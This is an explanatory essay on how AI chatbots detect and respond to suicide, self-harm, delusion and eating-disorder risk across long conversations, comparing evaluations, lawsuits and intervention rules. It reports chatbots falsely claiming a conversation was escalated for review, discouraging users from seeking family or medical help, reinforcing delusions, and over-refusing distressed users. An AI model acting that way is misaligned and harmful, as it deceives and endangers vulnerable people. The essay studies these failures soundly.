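A woman might tell an assistant in March that she sees no point in going on, then ask in April for help with her will. The assistant may miss the risk because it has no access to the March conversation, or because it has access but still treats the will as paperwork. Or a classifier may flag the request, but nobody looks at the flag until May. The imminence threshold is at fault only if a reviewer reads both conversations, worries about her, and closes the case because she gave no date.

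Companies and researchers need to tell these failures apart because each has a different remedy, even though they look the same to the woman, who gets no help in any of them. Most of the rules on suicidal users don't require the risk to be imminent. If ChatGPT ignores a clear sign of suicidal ideation, it is already breaking OpenAI's rule, and a lower threshold wouldn't help.

### Good on one message, worse over many

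Assistants do very well on single-message tests. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately to 97.2% of single messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, but in only 56% of scenarios that tested it over a whole conversation. Two models from late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, scored about 99% on single messages but 86% and 78% over whole conversations. Anthropic has since released newer models, which may score higher.

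Forgetting doesn't explain the whole gap, because the multi-turn evaluations also check whether Claude asks clarifying questions and offers resources without being overbearing. Still, publishing only the 97.2% would have given a very misleading picture of how Opus 4.1 handled a long conversation with someone in distress.

A long history can also make a model's replies worse. Anthropic took real conversations that users had shared, some of which older Claude models had handled badly, and had newer models continue them from the middle. A model treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73% and Opus 4.1 36%. A model that has spent three weeks helping someone withdraw from his friends may therefore be less likely to change course in the fourth.

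According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Having a Mental Health Crisis*, OpenAI acknowledged a related weakness after a family sued over their son's death in 2025: its safety guardrails degraded during longer interactions. This is a bad weakness when risk builds slowly, because it most affects the people who talk to the chatbot longest.

### What safety summaries add

Better performance within one conversation doesn't help when the warning signs are spread across several. In May 2026 OpenAI described its answer to this problem, called safety summaries. A model trained for the purpose writes short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. If a user said on Monday that they wanted to die, a note could lead ChatGPT to respond differently to an ambiguous request on Thursday.

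OpenAI tested the change on difficult simulated cases in which the risk became clear only over time. With GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, safe responses across several conversations improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. Within one long conversation, the gains were 50% and 16%, respectively.

OpenAI didn't publish the scores before or after the change, so we can't tell how large these gains are. If the 39% is a relative gain, as the wording suggests, it could describe any row of this table.

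| Safe responses before | Safe responses after | Still unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | 72% |
| 40% | 56% | 44% |
| 60% | 83% | 17% |
| 72% | 100% | 0% |

An assistant in the first row would still fail most of the people in these cases, while one in the last row would fail none. Since no score can exceed 100%, the figure implies that ChatGPT's old score was at most about 72%. It must therefore have failed at least 28% of the suicide and self-harm tests that ran across conversations, and at least 34% of those for harm to others. If OpenAI meant percentage points, these minimums would be higher. The cases were deliberately hard, so the rates don't apply to ordinary users, but they are good evidence that memory was a serious problem.

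OpenAI also had the notes rated in more than 4,000 evaluations, where they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Accuracy matters because a mistaken note about someone's suicidal thoughts could affect how ChatGPT treats them in later conversations. OpenAI found no meaningful loss of quality in everyday chats, but it didn't report how often ChatGPT writes a note about someone who is in no danger.

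The notes also depend on the model recognising warning signs. If it doesn't classify a remark about being a burden as a warning sign, it will write no note, and the next conversation will start with no record of the remark.

### The questions assistants don't ask

An assistant can see the whole conversation and still fail to find out how much danger someone is in. VERA-MH, an automated safety test from the mental health company Spring Health, checks for this. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) compared its ratings with clinicians' ratings. Language models played ten invented users, each at one of four levels of suicide risk (none, low, high or immediate), in 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro. Three clinicians then rated each conversation.

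In half of the conversations, the chatbot failed to ask about suicidal thoughts or safety when it should have. The automated judge produced this figure, and it agreed with the clinicians about as well as the clinicians agreed with each other. Since some of the 90 conversations involved users at no risk, the rate among users at risk must have been higher. The chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested asked more often, but the simulated users in that study disclosed suicidal thoughts in their first message, while some of Spring Health's users only hinted at them.

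An imminence threshold can't explain this result, because the chatbots also did badly with users at immediate risk, whom the threshold is meant to identify. In ten conversations with such users, the chatbots didn't stress emergency help or address obstacles to getting it. Ten is a lot, given that only 18.3% of clinicians' ratings put the user at the highest risk level.

The test is weaker on slow-building risk than its design suggests. The researchers told the simulated users to be more or less open about their thoughts, but clinicians who read the conversations recognised the intended degree of openness only 36.5% of the time. They recognised the intended risk level in 71.6% of ratings, and when they disagreed with it, they nearly always underestimated the risk. The simulated users may have conveyed their danger poorly, but so do real people who hide their intentions, and anyone who reads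 their messages will tend to underestimate the risk too.

Single questions can be ambiguous too. A 2025 study by McBain and colleagues at the research institute RAND used 30 questions about suicide that clinicians had sorted into five levels of risk. In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues put each of these questions 100 times to three versions of GPT-5 and to Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where several of them work.

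The GPT-5 models directly answered every question at the lowest level and very few at the highest. At the medium level, they answered 62% to 69% of the time. They differed more at the next level up, where GPT-5 answered 34% of the time and its successor, GPT-5.1, answered 79%.

Not all these answers are failures. Two of the medium questions ask for advice for someone who is having suicidal thoughts, and a good assistant should answer those. Ash directly answered only 18% of medium questions, but it also rarely answered questions at the lowest level, such as how many Americans die by suicide each year. Other medium questions would be harmless from a student but worrying from someone who had talked about dying an hour earlier. The test gives the model only the question, so it can't show whether a model would distinguish between the two. Doing so requires memory of what the person said earlier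 and the ability to interpret it well.

*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025), the largest simulation of this kind, gave models the conversation history. It started with 18 reported cases in which a chatbot had contributed to serious harm, three each for suicide, homicide, psychosis, depression, anorexia and addiction. It varied the person's age, gender and income to create 2,160 scenarios. In each one, the user's messages progressed through clinical stages, from early warning signs to a crisis. GPT-5, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 3 and Sao10K Euryale responded to every scenario.

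The simulation produced 157,054 turns. GPT-5-mini rated 53% of the replies after the opening stage as making further harm less likely, 37% as making it more likely, and 10% as doing neither. The models had the full conversation each time, and no reviewer had to decide whether anything was imminent, so failures in reading the conversation and following up probably explain the replies that made harm more likely.

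The 37% is an average over four very different models, so it doesn't describe any one product. GPT-5-mini received a description of the scenario but none of the earlier conversation, so it would have missed harm that came from ten mildly encouraging replies in a row. That is how a chatbot is most likely to make a slow decline worse.

### Do assistants respond better when the danger is closer?

A model could behave as if it had an imminence threshold even if its maker never wrote one. Such a model would respond poorly to someone who had suicidal thoughts but no plan, and much better once the person had a plan. An October 2026 test compares responses in these two situations.

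*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports on 960 simulated conversations, each 20 turns long, with four general-purpose assistants and two companion apps, Replika and three different characters on Character.AI. A language model played six users in Singapore, from a 13-year-old girl to a 68-year-old widow. The user had suicidal thoughts but no specific plan in half of the conversations, and had a plan in the other half. GPT-5.4 then checked each reply for recognition of the risk and for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as shaming the user or discouraging contact with other people.

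| Chatbot | Fully recognised the risk: thoughts only → plan | Five or more instances of harmful behaviour: thoughts only → plan |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% → 100% | 23% → 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% → 97% | 43% → 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% → 77% | 8–12% at both stages |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% → 70% | 65% → 100% |
| Character.AI | 62–88% → 17–28% | 85–93% over both stages |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini behaved somewhat better when the user had a plan, but they also recognised nearly every case of suicidal thoughts, so they weren't overlooking the earlier stage. Grok and Character.AI got worse as the danger grew, the opposite of what an imminence threshold would produce.

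Some of the fall in recognition may come from the scoring. The planning stage was harder to pass because a chatbot that missed even one message about a plan could not get full marks for the conversation. This might account for much of Claude's drop, since its rate of harmful behaviour stayed low, but it can't account for Grok's, because Grok's harmful behaviour also rose.

The referral rates look most like the effect of a threshold. The general-purpose assistants directed users to crisis help in 96.7% of conversations about a suicide plan, but in 82.9% of those about suicidal thoughts alone. About one in six simulated users in the second group got no referral in 20 turns. A company might defend that for someone with passing thoughts who mainly needs to talk, but many of the simulated users had several other warning signs. The companion apps gave referrals in only 17.9% of conversations about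 a plan and 5.4% of those about thoughts alone, so they did badly whether or not the danger was imminent.

Recognising the risk also did little to protect users. Grok fully recognised it in 85% of conversations, yet 82.5% of its conversations contained at least five instances of harmful behaviour. When the simulated widow said she sometimes wished God would take her, Grok understood her, but it thanked her for her trust and told her it wouldn't suggest seeing a doctor just then. As she went on, it offered to be there for her at three in the morning, in place of the people who could have helped.

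The researchers' framework includes an earlier stage, "early signs", which matters most for slow-building risk, but they didn't test it. Neil, the invented user, never gets past this stage. Six experts reviewed the stage definitions, and only four agreed with the definition of early signs, the lowest agreement for any stage.

### An audit that found few misses

Simulated users may not behave like real ones, so evidence from real conversations is valuable. Stamatis and colleagues examined 20,000 conversations with Ash, all from users who had agreed to share their data with researchers. In Ash, the model that talks to the user can offer crisis resources, and a separate classifier scans the user's messages and can show a banner with helplines.

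A language model searched the 20,000 conversations for mentions of suicide or self-injury and flagged 800. The classifier had already caught 456 of these. Clinical psychologists read the other 344 and found real risk in 80. Ash itself had given crisis resources in 77 of those 80. Both Ash and the classifier missed the remaining three, which were all about self-injury rather than suicide.

This good result shows the value of two layers. The classifier alone missed about one in seven of the risky conversations, or more if some of the 456 it flagged were false alarms. One user had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and for how close they were to acting. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier did not flag the messages, but the conversational model interpreted them correctly and offered crisis resources. The classifier could not connect the code with the user's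 earlier explanation, a plain memory failure that the second layer made up for.

Stamatis and colleagues describe their count of misses as a lower bound, because the psychologists read only conversations that the language model had flagged. The count leaves out any indirect sign that both the model and the classifier overlooked. The audit also defined success as giving crisis resources, which is narrower than helping. In one of the three misses, Ash gave no helpline number but talked the user through an urge to self-harm, and the user wrote afterwards that the urge had gone away.

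For slow-building risk, the bigger limitation is that the audit judged each session separately. In such an audit, Neil's six weeks would appear as separate sessions about job applications, a birthday and a dog. He doesn't mention suicide or self-injury in any of them, so all of them would count as safe. Although the audit shows that Ash rarely ignores someone who mentions suicide, it can't measure how often Ash misses people at risk who never mention it.

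### Warnings that nobody acted on

The most serious allegation about follow-up comes from the lawsuit that led to OpenAI's admission about long conversations. Matt and Maria Raine sued the company in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide that April. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking help from his family, and that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content but didn't intervene, according to Ars Technica's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*.

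If the allegation is true, the system flagged the danger hundreds of times, so neither poor detection nor a lack of explicit signs can explain the failure. An imminence threshold doesn't explain it well either. OpenAI did not introduce parental alerts until September 2025, and it wasn't referring self-harm cases to the police, as Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that month. The company therefore had few ways to involve another person, however imminent the danger became. Memory may also have played a part, if the system logged each flag separately and nothing counted them. Even a crude rule, such as having a person review an account after its tenth flag, would have picked out this one early.

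Human review only helps if there are enough reviewers. The Pulitzer Center reported that OpenAI's small team could not keep up. With such a backlog, a person can meet every condition in the rules and still wait too long for review.

Users may also believe that help is coming when it isn't. In May 2025, Allan Brooks spent nearly a month talking to ChatGPT, which encouraged him to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands. When he realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know. It replied that it would escalate the conversation for internal review and that his distress had automatically triggered a moderation flag. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, calls these false promises. They gave Brooks a reason to stop asking for human review after he had recognised the danger himself.

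The results of the October 2026 test of ChatGPT's parental alerts are harder to explain. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, received alerts only from accounts with weeks of conversation about sensitive topics, and none from newly linked accounts. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports two alerts in total.

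The testers concluded that alerts depend more on an account's history than on the severity of what a teenager says. If so, OpenAI's system has the opposite flaw to an imminence threshold. It might eventually alert the parents of a teenager who had been sad for a month, but not the parents of one who opened a new account and described a plan for tonight.

The start-up delay that OpenAI blamed for the missing alerts would produce much the same pattern, because an account with weeks of sensitive conversations is also an older account. The testers dispute OpenAI's explanation, and they could settle the question by linking a new account, leaving it unused for a month, and then sending one explicit message. If no alert came, the delay couldn't be the reason.

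The institute ran the same prompts before and after OpenAI launched its version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. After the launch, ChatGPT still missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals the testers thought it should have made. The model made these errors inside the conversation, where OpenAI's rules don't require the risk to be imminent.

### Neil under two rules

None of these tests follows one person for six weeks, so we will use Neil's case to compare two rules. Under an imminence rule, the assistant may act only if he gives a sign that he will come to serious harm very soon. Under a pattern rule, it counts the different warning signs he has shown in the past 60 days, using the list that Glasner and colleagues gave Sona. At two signs, it asks him directly about suicide. At four, it tells him that it may contact his sister, and a person reviews the case.

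| Week | New sign | Imminence rule | Pattern rule, no memory | Pattern rule, 60 days of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None on the list | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| 2 | Withdrawal | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing (one sign) |
| 3 | Sense of being a burden | Nothing | Nothing | Direct question (two) |
| 4 | Hopelessness | Nothing | Nothing | Question again (three) |
| 5 | Giving things away | Nothing | Nothing | Warning to Neil and human review (four) |
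| 6 | Sudden calm | Nothing | Nothing | Second review (five) |

If the assistant starts each week with no record of the last, it sees only one new sign at a time, so replacing the imminence rule with the pattern rule wouldn't help Neil. Giving the assistant memory but keeping the imminence rule wouldn't lead to an alert either, because a reviewer who read all six weeks would still find no date or plan.

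The outcomes in the last column also depend on the model reading every sign correctly. If it mistakes the polite excuses in the second week for ordinary social tiredness, the direct question comes in the fourth week and the human review in the sixth, a delay of one week. If it also treats the advertisement for the dog as a simple writing task, no review happens, and Neil loses the chance that somebody calls his sister.

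He might also say he's fine when the assistant asks in the third week. Around half of suicidal people tell nobody, and a pattern rule can't change that. But the assistant would at least have asked, and it could weigh his answer with the other evidence when he brings up the dog.

The pattern rule also has a serious gap. If it only counted signs, it would do nothing when a stranger opens a new account and types that she will not be alive tomorrow, because she has shown only one sign. The testers suspected this failure in ChatGPT's parental alerts. The rule would therefore need an exception for emergencies, and imminence is an obvious basis for one. The rule would also question some people who are not in crisis but are tired, short of money and moving house.

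### Delusions and eating disorders

Both rules so far depend on the danger being an act that someone might see coming, such as a suicide or an attack. But a delusion may already be causing harm. Brooks was harmed throughout the month he believed he had a mission to save the world, though he may never have been close to hurting himself or anyone else. An assistant following an imminence rule would have had no reason to interrupt him at any point.

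Waiting to intervene can also be dangerous. According to Axios, The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that a 56-year-old man had killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT reinforced his paranoid delusions. The case shows how severe the outcome can be when a delusion has months to develop, though it doesn't prove that the chatbot caused the deaths.

A pattern rule suits delusions better, because psychosis often develops gradually. In a four-stage clinical model that Archiwaranguprok and colleagues used, the chance of developing a psychotic disorder rises from 6% at the first stage to 49% at the last. Even at the third stage it is only 28%, so sending someone to the person's home would usually be wrong. But if the assistant just stopped agreeing with the person and suggested some sleep, it would do little harm in the 72% of cases where no disorder develops.

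Hours of use might be another sign. In 2024, researchers at OpenAI and MIT recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for a month, and the heaviest users had the worst outcomes, according to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. Lonely or unwell people may use it more, so heavy use may be a symptom rather than a cause. Either way, it could be a useful warning sign, and no single message would reveal it.

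But a pattern rule applied only to the user's messages would miss the chatbot's part in these conversations. ChatGPT had been reinforcing Brooks's beliefs, and when Adler went through the transcripts, he found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged the chatbot's messages. It isn't clear whether OpenAI was running those tools on live conversations at the time and failed to follow up, or had working tools that it wasn't using. The right intervention would have been to change the model's behaviour, which wouldn't have reduced Brooks's privacy or required predicting what he might do.

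Companies have made some progress on that. Three Anthropic models from late 2025 scored 70% to 85% lower than Claude Opus 4.1 on encouraging users' delusions and telling people what they want to hear. Like OpenAI, Anthropic reported these gains without absolute rates. The same models did poorly at taking over older conversations in which Claude might have been too agreeable. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected course appropriately 37% of the time, and Opus 4.5 only 10%. Anthropic hadn't selected those conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed little correction, but it acknowledged that all three models had a lot of room to improve.

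An imminence rule suits eating disorders even less well. The person usually doesn't want to die, and the physical damage builds over months, so there may never be a message that suggests imminent danger. By the time the danger is imminent, it is a medical emergency that the user may not notice or mention. English witnesses described the same problem in hospital care for eating disorders.

Many of the requests are also ordinary. Millions of people ask chatbots about diets and exercise, and the same question can be harmless from one person and dangerous from another who has been losing weight for months. An assistant with a good memory and a pattern rule could tell the two apart. Models that see only the question do badly. Stamatis and colleagues ran ten prompts about eating disorders, written by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, 100 times each. An automated judge rated 18% of GPT-5's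 replies as harmful, 58% of GPT-5.1's and 54% of GPT-5.2's. The rates were lower for the centre's prompts about suicide and self-harm, at 12%, 44% and 29% respectively. The researchers tested the models through OpenAI's developer interface, so ChatGPT's extra safeguards might have stopped some of these replies.

In August 2026, OpenAI said it was adding parental notifications about eating disorders, although testers who discussed disordered eating on new accounts received none. Adults have less protection. When OpenAI introduced safety summaries, it limited them to suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and named biology and cybersecurity as areas where it might use similar methods next. If a woman has asked ChatGPT for a stricter diet every week since spring, it may therefore answer each request without any safety note about the earlier ones.

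## What would a lower threshold cost?

A lower threshold means acting on earlier or weaker signs than an imminence threshold allows. ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users, so even a rare mistake would happen millions of times. A service with a few thousand users could tolerate a pattern rule that sometimes leads the assistant to question people who aren't in crisis. How much harm a lower threshold does also depends heavily on what the company does with each alert.

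### False alarms among 1.2 billion users

Nobody knows how many of these users are in immediate danger, so the calculation has to start with a guess. If they died by suicide at roughly the worldwide rate of 9 in 100,000 a year, about 2,000 would die each week. Serious attempts are several times as common as deaths. Suppose, then, that one user in 100,000, or 12,000 people, will make a serious attempt within the week.

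Suppose also that a detector flags 80% of those people and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would perform much better than the suicide prediction algorithms that Spittal and colleagues reviewed, but it would still raise 12 million false alerts a week to find 9,600 people.

The only input that varies in the table is the share of safe users whom the detector flags. The last column is based on a reviewer who spends five minutes on each alert and reads alerts for 30 hours a week.

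| Safe users wrongly flagged | True alerts a week | False alerts a week | False alerts per true alert | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,600 | 12 million | 1,250 | 33,400 |
| 0.1% | 9,600 | 1.2 million | 125 | 3,400 |
| 0.01% | 9,600 | 120,000 | 12.5 | 360 |

A company that lowers its threshold moves up this table, because its detector starts flagging people on weaker signs. The detector also finds more of the people in danger, but there are few left to find. If the change raises the share of people in danger it finds from 80% to 95% and its false alarm rate from 0.1% to 1%, the company finds 1,800 more people and raises 10.8 million more false alerts, or 6,000 for each additional person found.

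OpenAI's 2025 estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent gives a rough check on the middle row. At that rate, about 1.8 million weekly users would now show such signs. Even if all 12,000 people in danger were among them, sending an alert for everyone in this group would produce about 149 false alarms for each correct alert. OpenAI accepts this trade-off in a footnote, writing that "to get useful recall, we have to tolerate some false positives" (recall is another word for sensitivity).

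Many of these alerts, though, count as false only because the detector was meant to find people in immediate danger. Someone who isn't about to attempt suicide may still be miserable and glad that somebody asked.

### Reviewers, families and police

OpenAI's small review team already can't keep up, so even the 360 people in the last row might be a large expansion. Hiring them wouldn't make their decisions consistent, either. OpenAI reports that clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time when judging whether ChatGPT had replied well in sensitive conversations, and it is probably harder to judge whether a stranger is in immediate danger.

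If the company skipped review and messaged a relative after every alert in the middle row, 1.2 million families a week would get a frightening false alarm. The same families would get many of them, since a detector that wrongly flags one chapter of a crime novel will probably flag the next. By the fourth, the novelist's sister might reasonably stop checking on her, even in a week when something was wrong.

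Suppose reviewers read those alerts first, dismiss 95% of the false ones and keep 90% of the true ones, which is better than clinicians have managed. About 60,000 false alerts and 8,600 true ones would remain each week. If each led to a police visit, officers would make roughly seven unnecessary visits for each one that reached someone in danger. For comparison, OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026. Unnecessary visits can also harm people, some of whom end up in hospital against their will or in a confrontation with armed officers.

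### Do models back away from people at risk?

A lower threshold could also harm the conversation itself if it teaches a model to steer away from the subject of suicide. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, found something like this avoidance in OLMo-2-32b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

In July 2025, 43 American therapists and trainees played five fictional clients in conversations with the model. Each message introduced one known risk factor, such as hopelessness, a past suicide attempt or a diagnosis of depression, until the conversation included all seven. The therapists wrote the messages in their own words and marked each reply for five things a clinician would expect in a good reply.

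The model nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged the client to seek support from someone, but it invited the client to keep talking about the problem in only 14% of the 829 replies. These invitations became rarer as the conversation went on. By the seventh message, a client who mentioned past self-harm had an estimated 0.8% chance of getting one. Over the same messages, the model became more likely to name the risk, so a client who kept disclosing could feel less welcome to talk about the danger as the model pointed it out.

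The study can't show that safety training caused this. Every message contained a risk factor, so the study had no ordinary conversations for comparison, and OLMo's replies may rarely encourage people to say more on any topic. The therapists also rated replies to their own messages, and nobody measured how a suicidal person would react.

The model's age matters more. In 2025, OLMo-2-32b performed about as well as GPT-4o mini, which was already a small, cheap model. The 17 chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested in September 2026 behaved very differently. After the simulated user turned down outside help, 14 of them offered to continue the conversation in at least 82.5% of their replies.

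In all five product lines where the researchers could compare two versions, the newer chatbot stopped recommending outside help after fewer refusals. Across the chatbots tested, Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 refusals out of a possible 10, while Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped after the first. Neither approach is obviously right. A user who has refused nine times won't be persuaded by a tenth phone number, but a model that stops at once may miss the chance to persuade someone who was only hesitant. The chatbots that stopped soonest were also the most likely to present themselves as the user's support.

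Of the 8,818 replies in which chatbots urged outside help, only 2% included a question about why the user was refusing it. The user might have had a bad experience with a helpline, or have no private place to make a call, and a chatbot could help with either if it knew.

### Labels without instructions

One simple way to lower a threshold is to have a classifier add a label to more conversations, warning the model that the user may be suicidal. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such a label on eight models, using about 3,250 social media posts about suicide or self-harm. Each model received every post in four versions: alone, with a label describing its content, with a response protocol that clinicians had written, and with both. Another model then judged whether each reply refused to engage and checked it for 29 possible faults, such as ignoring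 the person's distress or giving inaccurate information.

With no label or protocol, Phi-4-mini failed to engage with 21% to 28% of the posts, depending on the dataset, Llama-3.1-8B with 9.5% to 19%, and GPT-4o-mini with 3% to 7%. The other five models hardly ever failed to engage. The three models that refused are all small, and two date from 2024, so outright refusal seems to be mostly a problem with older or cheaper systems. Companies still build products on such systems because they cost little to run.

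The label alone made the models more willing to engage, but it often made their replies worse. On posts from a Reddit forum about suicide, Llama's refusals fell from 12.9% to 1.2%, while the share of its replies with at least one fault rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. With the label, Gemma-3-27B became more attentive to posts from X, but the share of its replies with inaccurate information rose from 13.6% to 63.2%. The inaccuracies included irrelevant sources of help and unnecessary advice to escalate. Critics fear this kind of over-response, which occurred when the models were told about a risk but not what to do about it.

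The protocol had instructions for three levels of concern, from putting immediate safety and crisis services first at the highest to listening without escalating at the lowest. With both the protocol and the label, faults fell in all 24 combinations of model and dataset, and only 2% to 3% of replies to the Reddit posts still had one. The judge may have scored replies higher because the protocol resembled its own checklist, but that probably doesn't explain all of such a large improvement.

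Goel and colleagues also compared the models' internal activity on ordinary harmful requests and on harmless ones, and isolated the pattern associated with refusing. None of these requests involved suicide, yet the pattern still predicted which suicidal posts Phi-4-mini and Llama would refuse. These models may therefore refuse a suicidal person through the same mechanism that makes them refuse someone asking for help with a crime. When the researchers suppressed the pattern, refusals almost disappeared, but faults became more common in five of six comparisons, so a company can't fix a model that refuses too much just by making it refuse less.

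### Would people stop telling chatbots?

Opponents of a lower threshold often argue that people will hide their suicidal thoughts if they expect a chatbot to report them. In the opinion piece *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, Miers and Yeh, a law professor and a law student, argue that fear of unwanted intervention already keeps people from seeking help. They also say that conversations with chatbots are more candid because the companies are generally reluctant to call the police.

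That is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it directly. A direct test would compare what similar people tell a chatbot when they do and don't expect it to alert someone. OpenAI could run a rough version by checking whether users mention suicide less often after they add a Trusted Contact.

The survey by Varadarajan and colleagues is the closest thing to evidence. About one in five participants turned to AI partly because they were afraid to tell a professional, but only 5.9% gave fear or distrust of the care system as their main reason. For 49%, the main reason concerned other people, such as not wanting to burden them or be judged by them. The survey recruited only people who already use AI for support, so it would have missed anyone too worried about monitoring to start.

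These answers suggest that companies should worry that alerts to relatives could also deter users from speaking openly. The most common reason, which 62.4% gave, was not wanting to burden or worry another person, and a message to a relative does that. For many of these users, an alert to a sister might be a stronger reason to keep quiet than a remote chance of a police visit, even though the alert ranks as milder on the ladder of response levels. People who feel this way can decline to name a Trusted Contact, but a teenager whose account is linked to a parent's can't so easily avoid an alert.

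Criminal cases have also prompted worries about self-censorship. 虎嗅网's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese news article, recounts how a 25-year-old former Goldman Sachs analyst in Florida told ChatGPT that he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which passed the chats to the local sheriff about six days before his arrest. He pleaded guilty to three charges and got eight years' probation, with an ankle monitor for the first two. The article suggests, from this one case, that others may now censor themselves and that people who need help may go unnoticed. But a company that never reported threats could leave potential victims unaware of them, and the man had told ChatGPT that the woman didn't know about his.

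Users want different things. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, the highest-ranked reply to suicidal thoughts was for the AI to acknowledge the person first and then show standard crisis resources. Participants were split on connecting the person to a human immediately, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last. *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an earlier survey of US adults who had used a chatbot during a crisis, most wanted as much help as possible, including referrals elsewhere, and worried less about potential harms. A single rule for when to connect users to a human would therefore go against what many of them want.

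Users agreed more about honesty. Participants in the newer survey rated it the most important of seven qualities in an AI that gives emotional support. Openness about the limits of privacy came second, and warmth came last. If a chatbot explained in advance what might lead to an alert, users would keep some things from it. But if they only found out afterwards, they could stop trusting it altogether, and they would probably tell their friends.

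### Scanning and records of distress

One privacy objection is that, to find the few people in danger, a company has to run its detector over everyone's conversations, including those of people who never agreed to a mental health check. Lowering the threshold would hardly change this, because a company that acts only on imminent danger has to scan just as widely.

A lower threshold would create more records flagging users as possibly suicidal. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the service in the table would produce about 62 million mistaken flags a year. A flag can do harm for as long as it is stored, even if nobody acts on it. It could come out in a data breach, or a former spouse's lawyer might ask for it in a custody dispute. In the first half of 2026, governments sent OpenAI 146 requests for the content of users' conversations and another 620 for other account data. These numbers are tiny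 relative to the user base, and they cover every kind of investigation.

A company could reduce this risk by deleting a flag as soon as a reviewer dismisses it, but outsiders need those records to find out how often the system is wrong. The company could keep anonymous counts and a small, well-protected sample for auditors, though conversations about suicide are often so personal that removing the name doesn't hide who wrote them.

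### Liability and the reflexive helpline message

Some critics blame the law for companies' clumsiest responses. Miers and Yeh argue that because a company can't predict which conversations will end in a death and may be liable for any of them, its safest course is to give the 988 number at the first mention of distress or end the chat. Either could make a desperate person feel dismissed. Kaveladze and colleagues give the example of a teenager who opens up for the first time and gets a stock referral. Several of them work or have worked for Microsoft, which sells its own chatbot, but survey evidence offers their concern some support. Of the people Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed, 81.2% had received generic or repetitive replies, and those who got them more often also reported worse outcomes, such as feeling worse afterwards.

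In Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide*, Miers and Yeh want chatbot companies that try to help people in distress to have protection similar to Section 230. Congress passed that law in response to a 1990s American court ruling that exposed a website to more liability because it moderated what users posted. Section 230 lets websites moderate without becoming liable for what they miss.

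The lawsuits against OpenAI partly support this reasoning. Adam Raine's parents rely on the 377 messages that the company's systems flagged, and the Tumbler Ridge families rely on what its reviewers read. A company that had never monitored conversations would have left plaintiffs less evidence, which is a bad incentive if we want companies to monitor them.

But the comparison with Section 230 is flawed because that law protects websites from liability for what other people write, while a chatbot company's own product writes the replies. A Techdirt reader commented that shops would immediately stop selling a physical product that occasionally talked people into suicide. A broad shield would protect a company whose chatbot encouraged a user's suicide as well as one whose attempt to help failed. Kaveladze and colleagues propose a narrower protection for developers who can show that their product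 follows agreed guidelines for crisis support. This would reward good practice without excusing bad practice, but someone would first have to write guidelines that require more than giving users a phone number.

The critics' prediction has so far come only partly true. Techdirt expected California's law to make chatbots bombard users with helpline numbers at any hint of distress, or cut them off. When Nepal and colleagues tested chatbots more than eight months after the law took effect, the chatbots almost always recommended outside help at first, but most of them also kept talking. The test used the models without the consumer apps' extra safeguards, and lawyers' caution might be more evident in those apps.

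### What a caring question costs

Most of these problems come from human review, alerts and police visits. If the detector with 12 million false alerts a week only prompted the assistant to ask how someone was coping, 12 million people a week would get a question they didn't need. They could answer it in a few seconds, and nobody else would know.

Judd and colleagues cite a research review which found that asking about suicide in clinical settings doesn't cause suicidal thoughts and may reduce them. That evidence comes from questions asked by people, but a chatbot's question would have to affect people very differently to be dangerous.

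Asking users whether they are all right becomes a burden if the question comes too often or in the wrong place. Someone who asks for a sad poem every evening will soon tire of reassuring a machine, and may have stopped reading the question by the night it matters. A model can limit this by remembering the last answer and asking in its own words rather than repeating a script.

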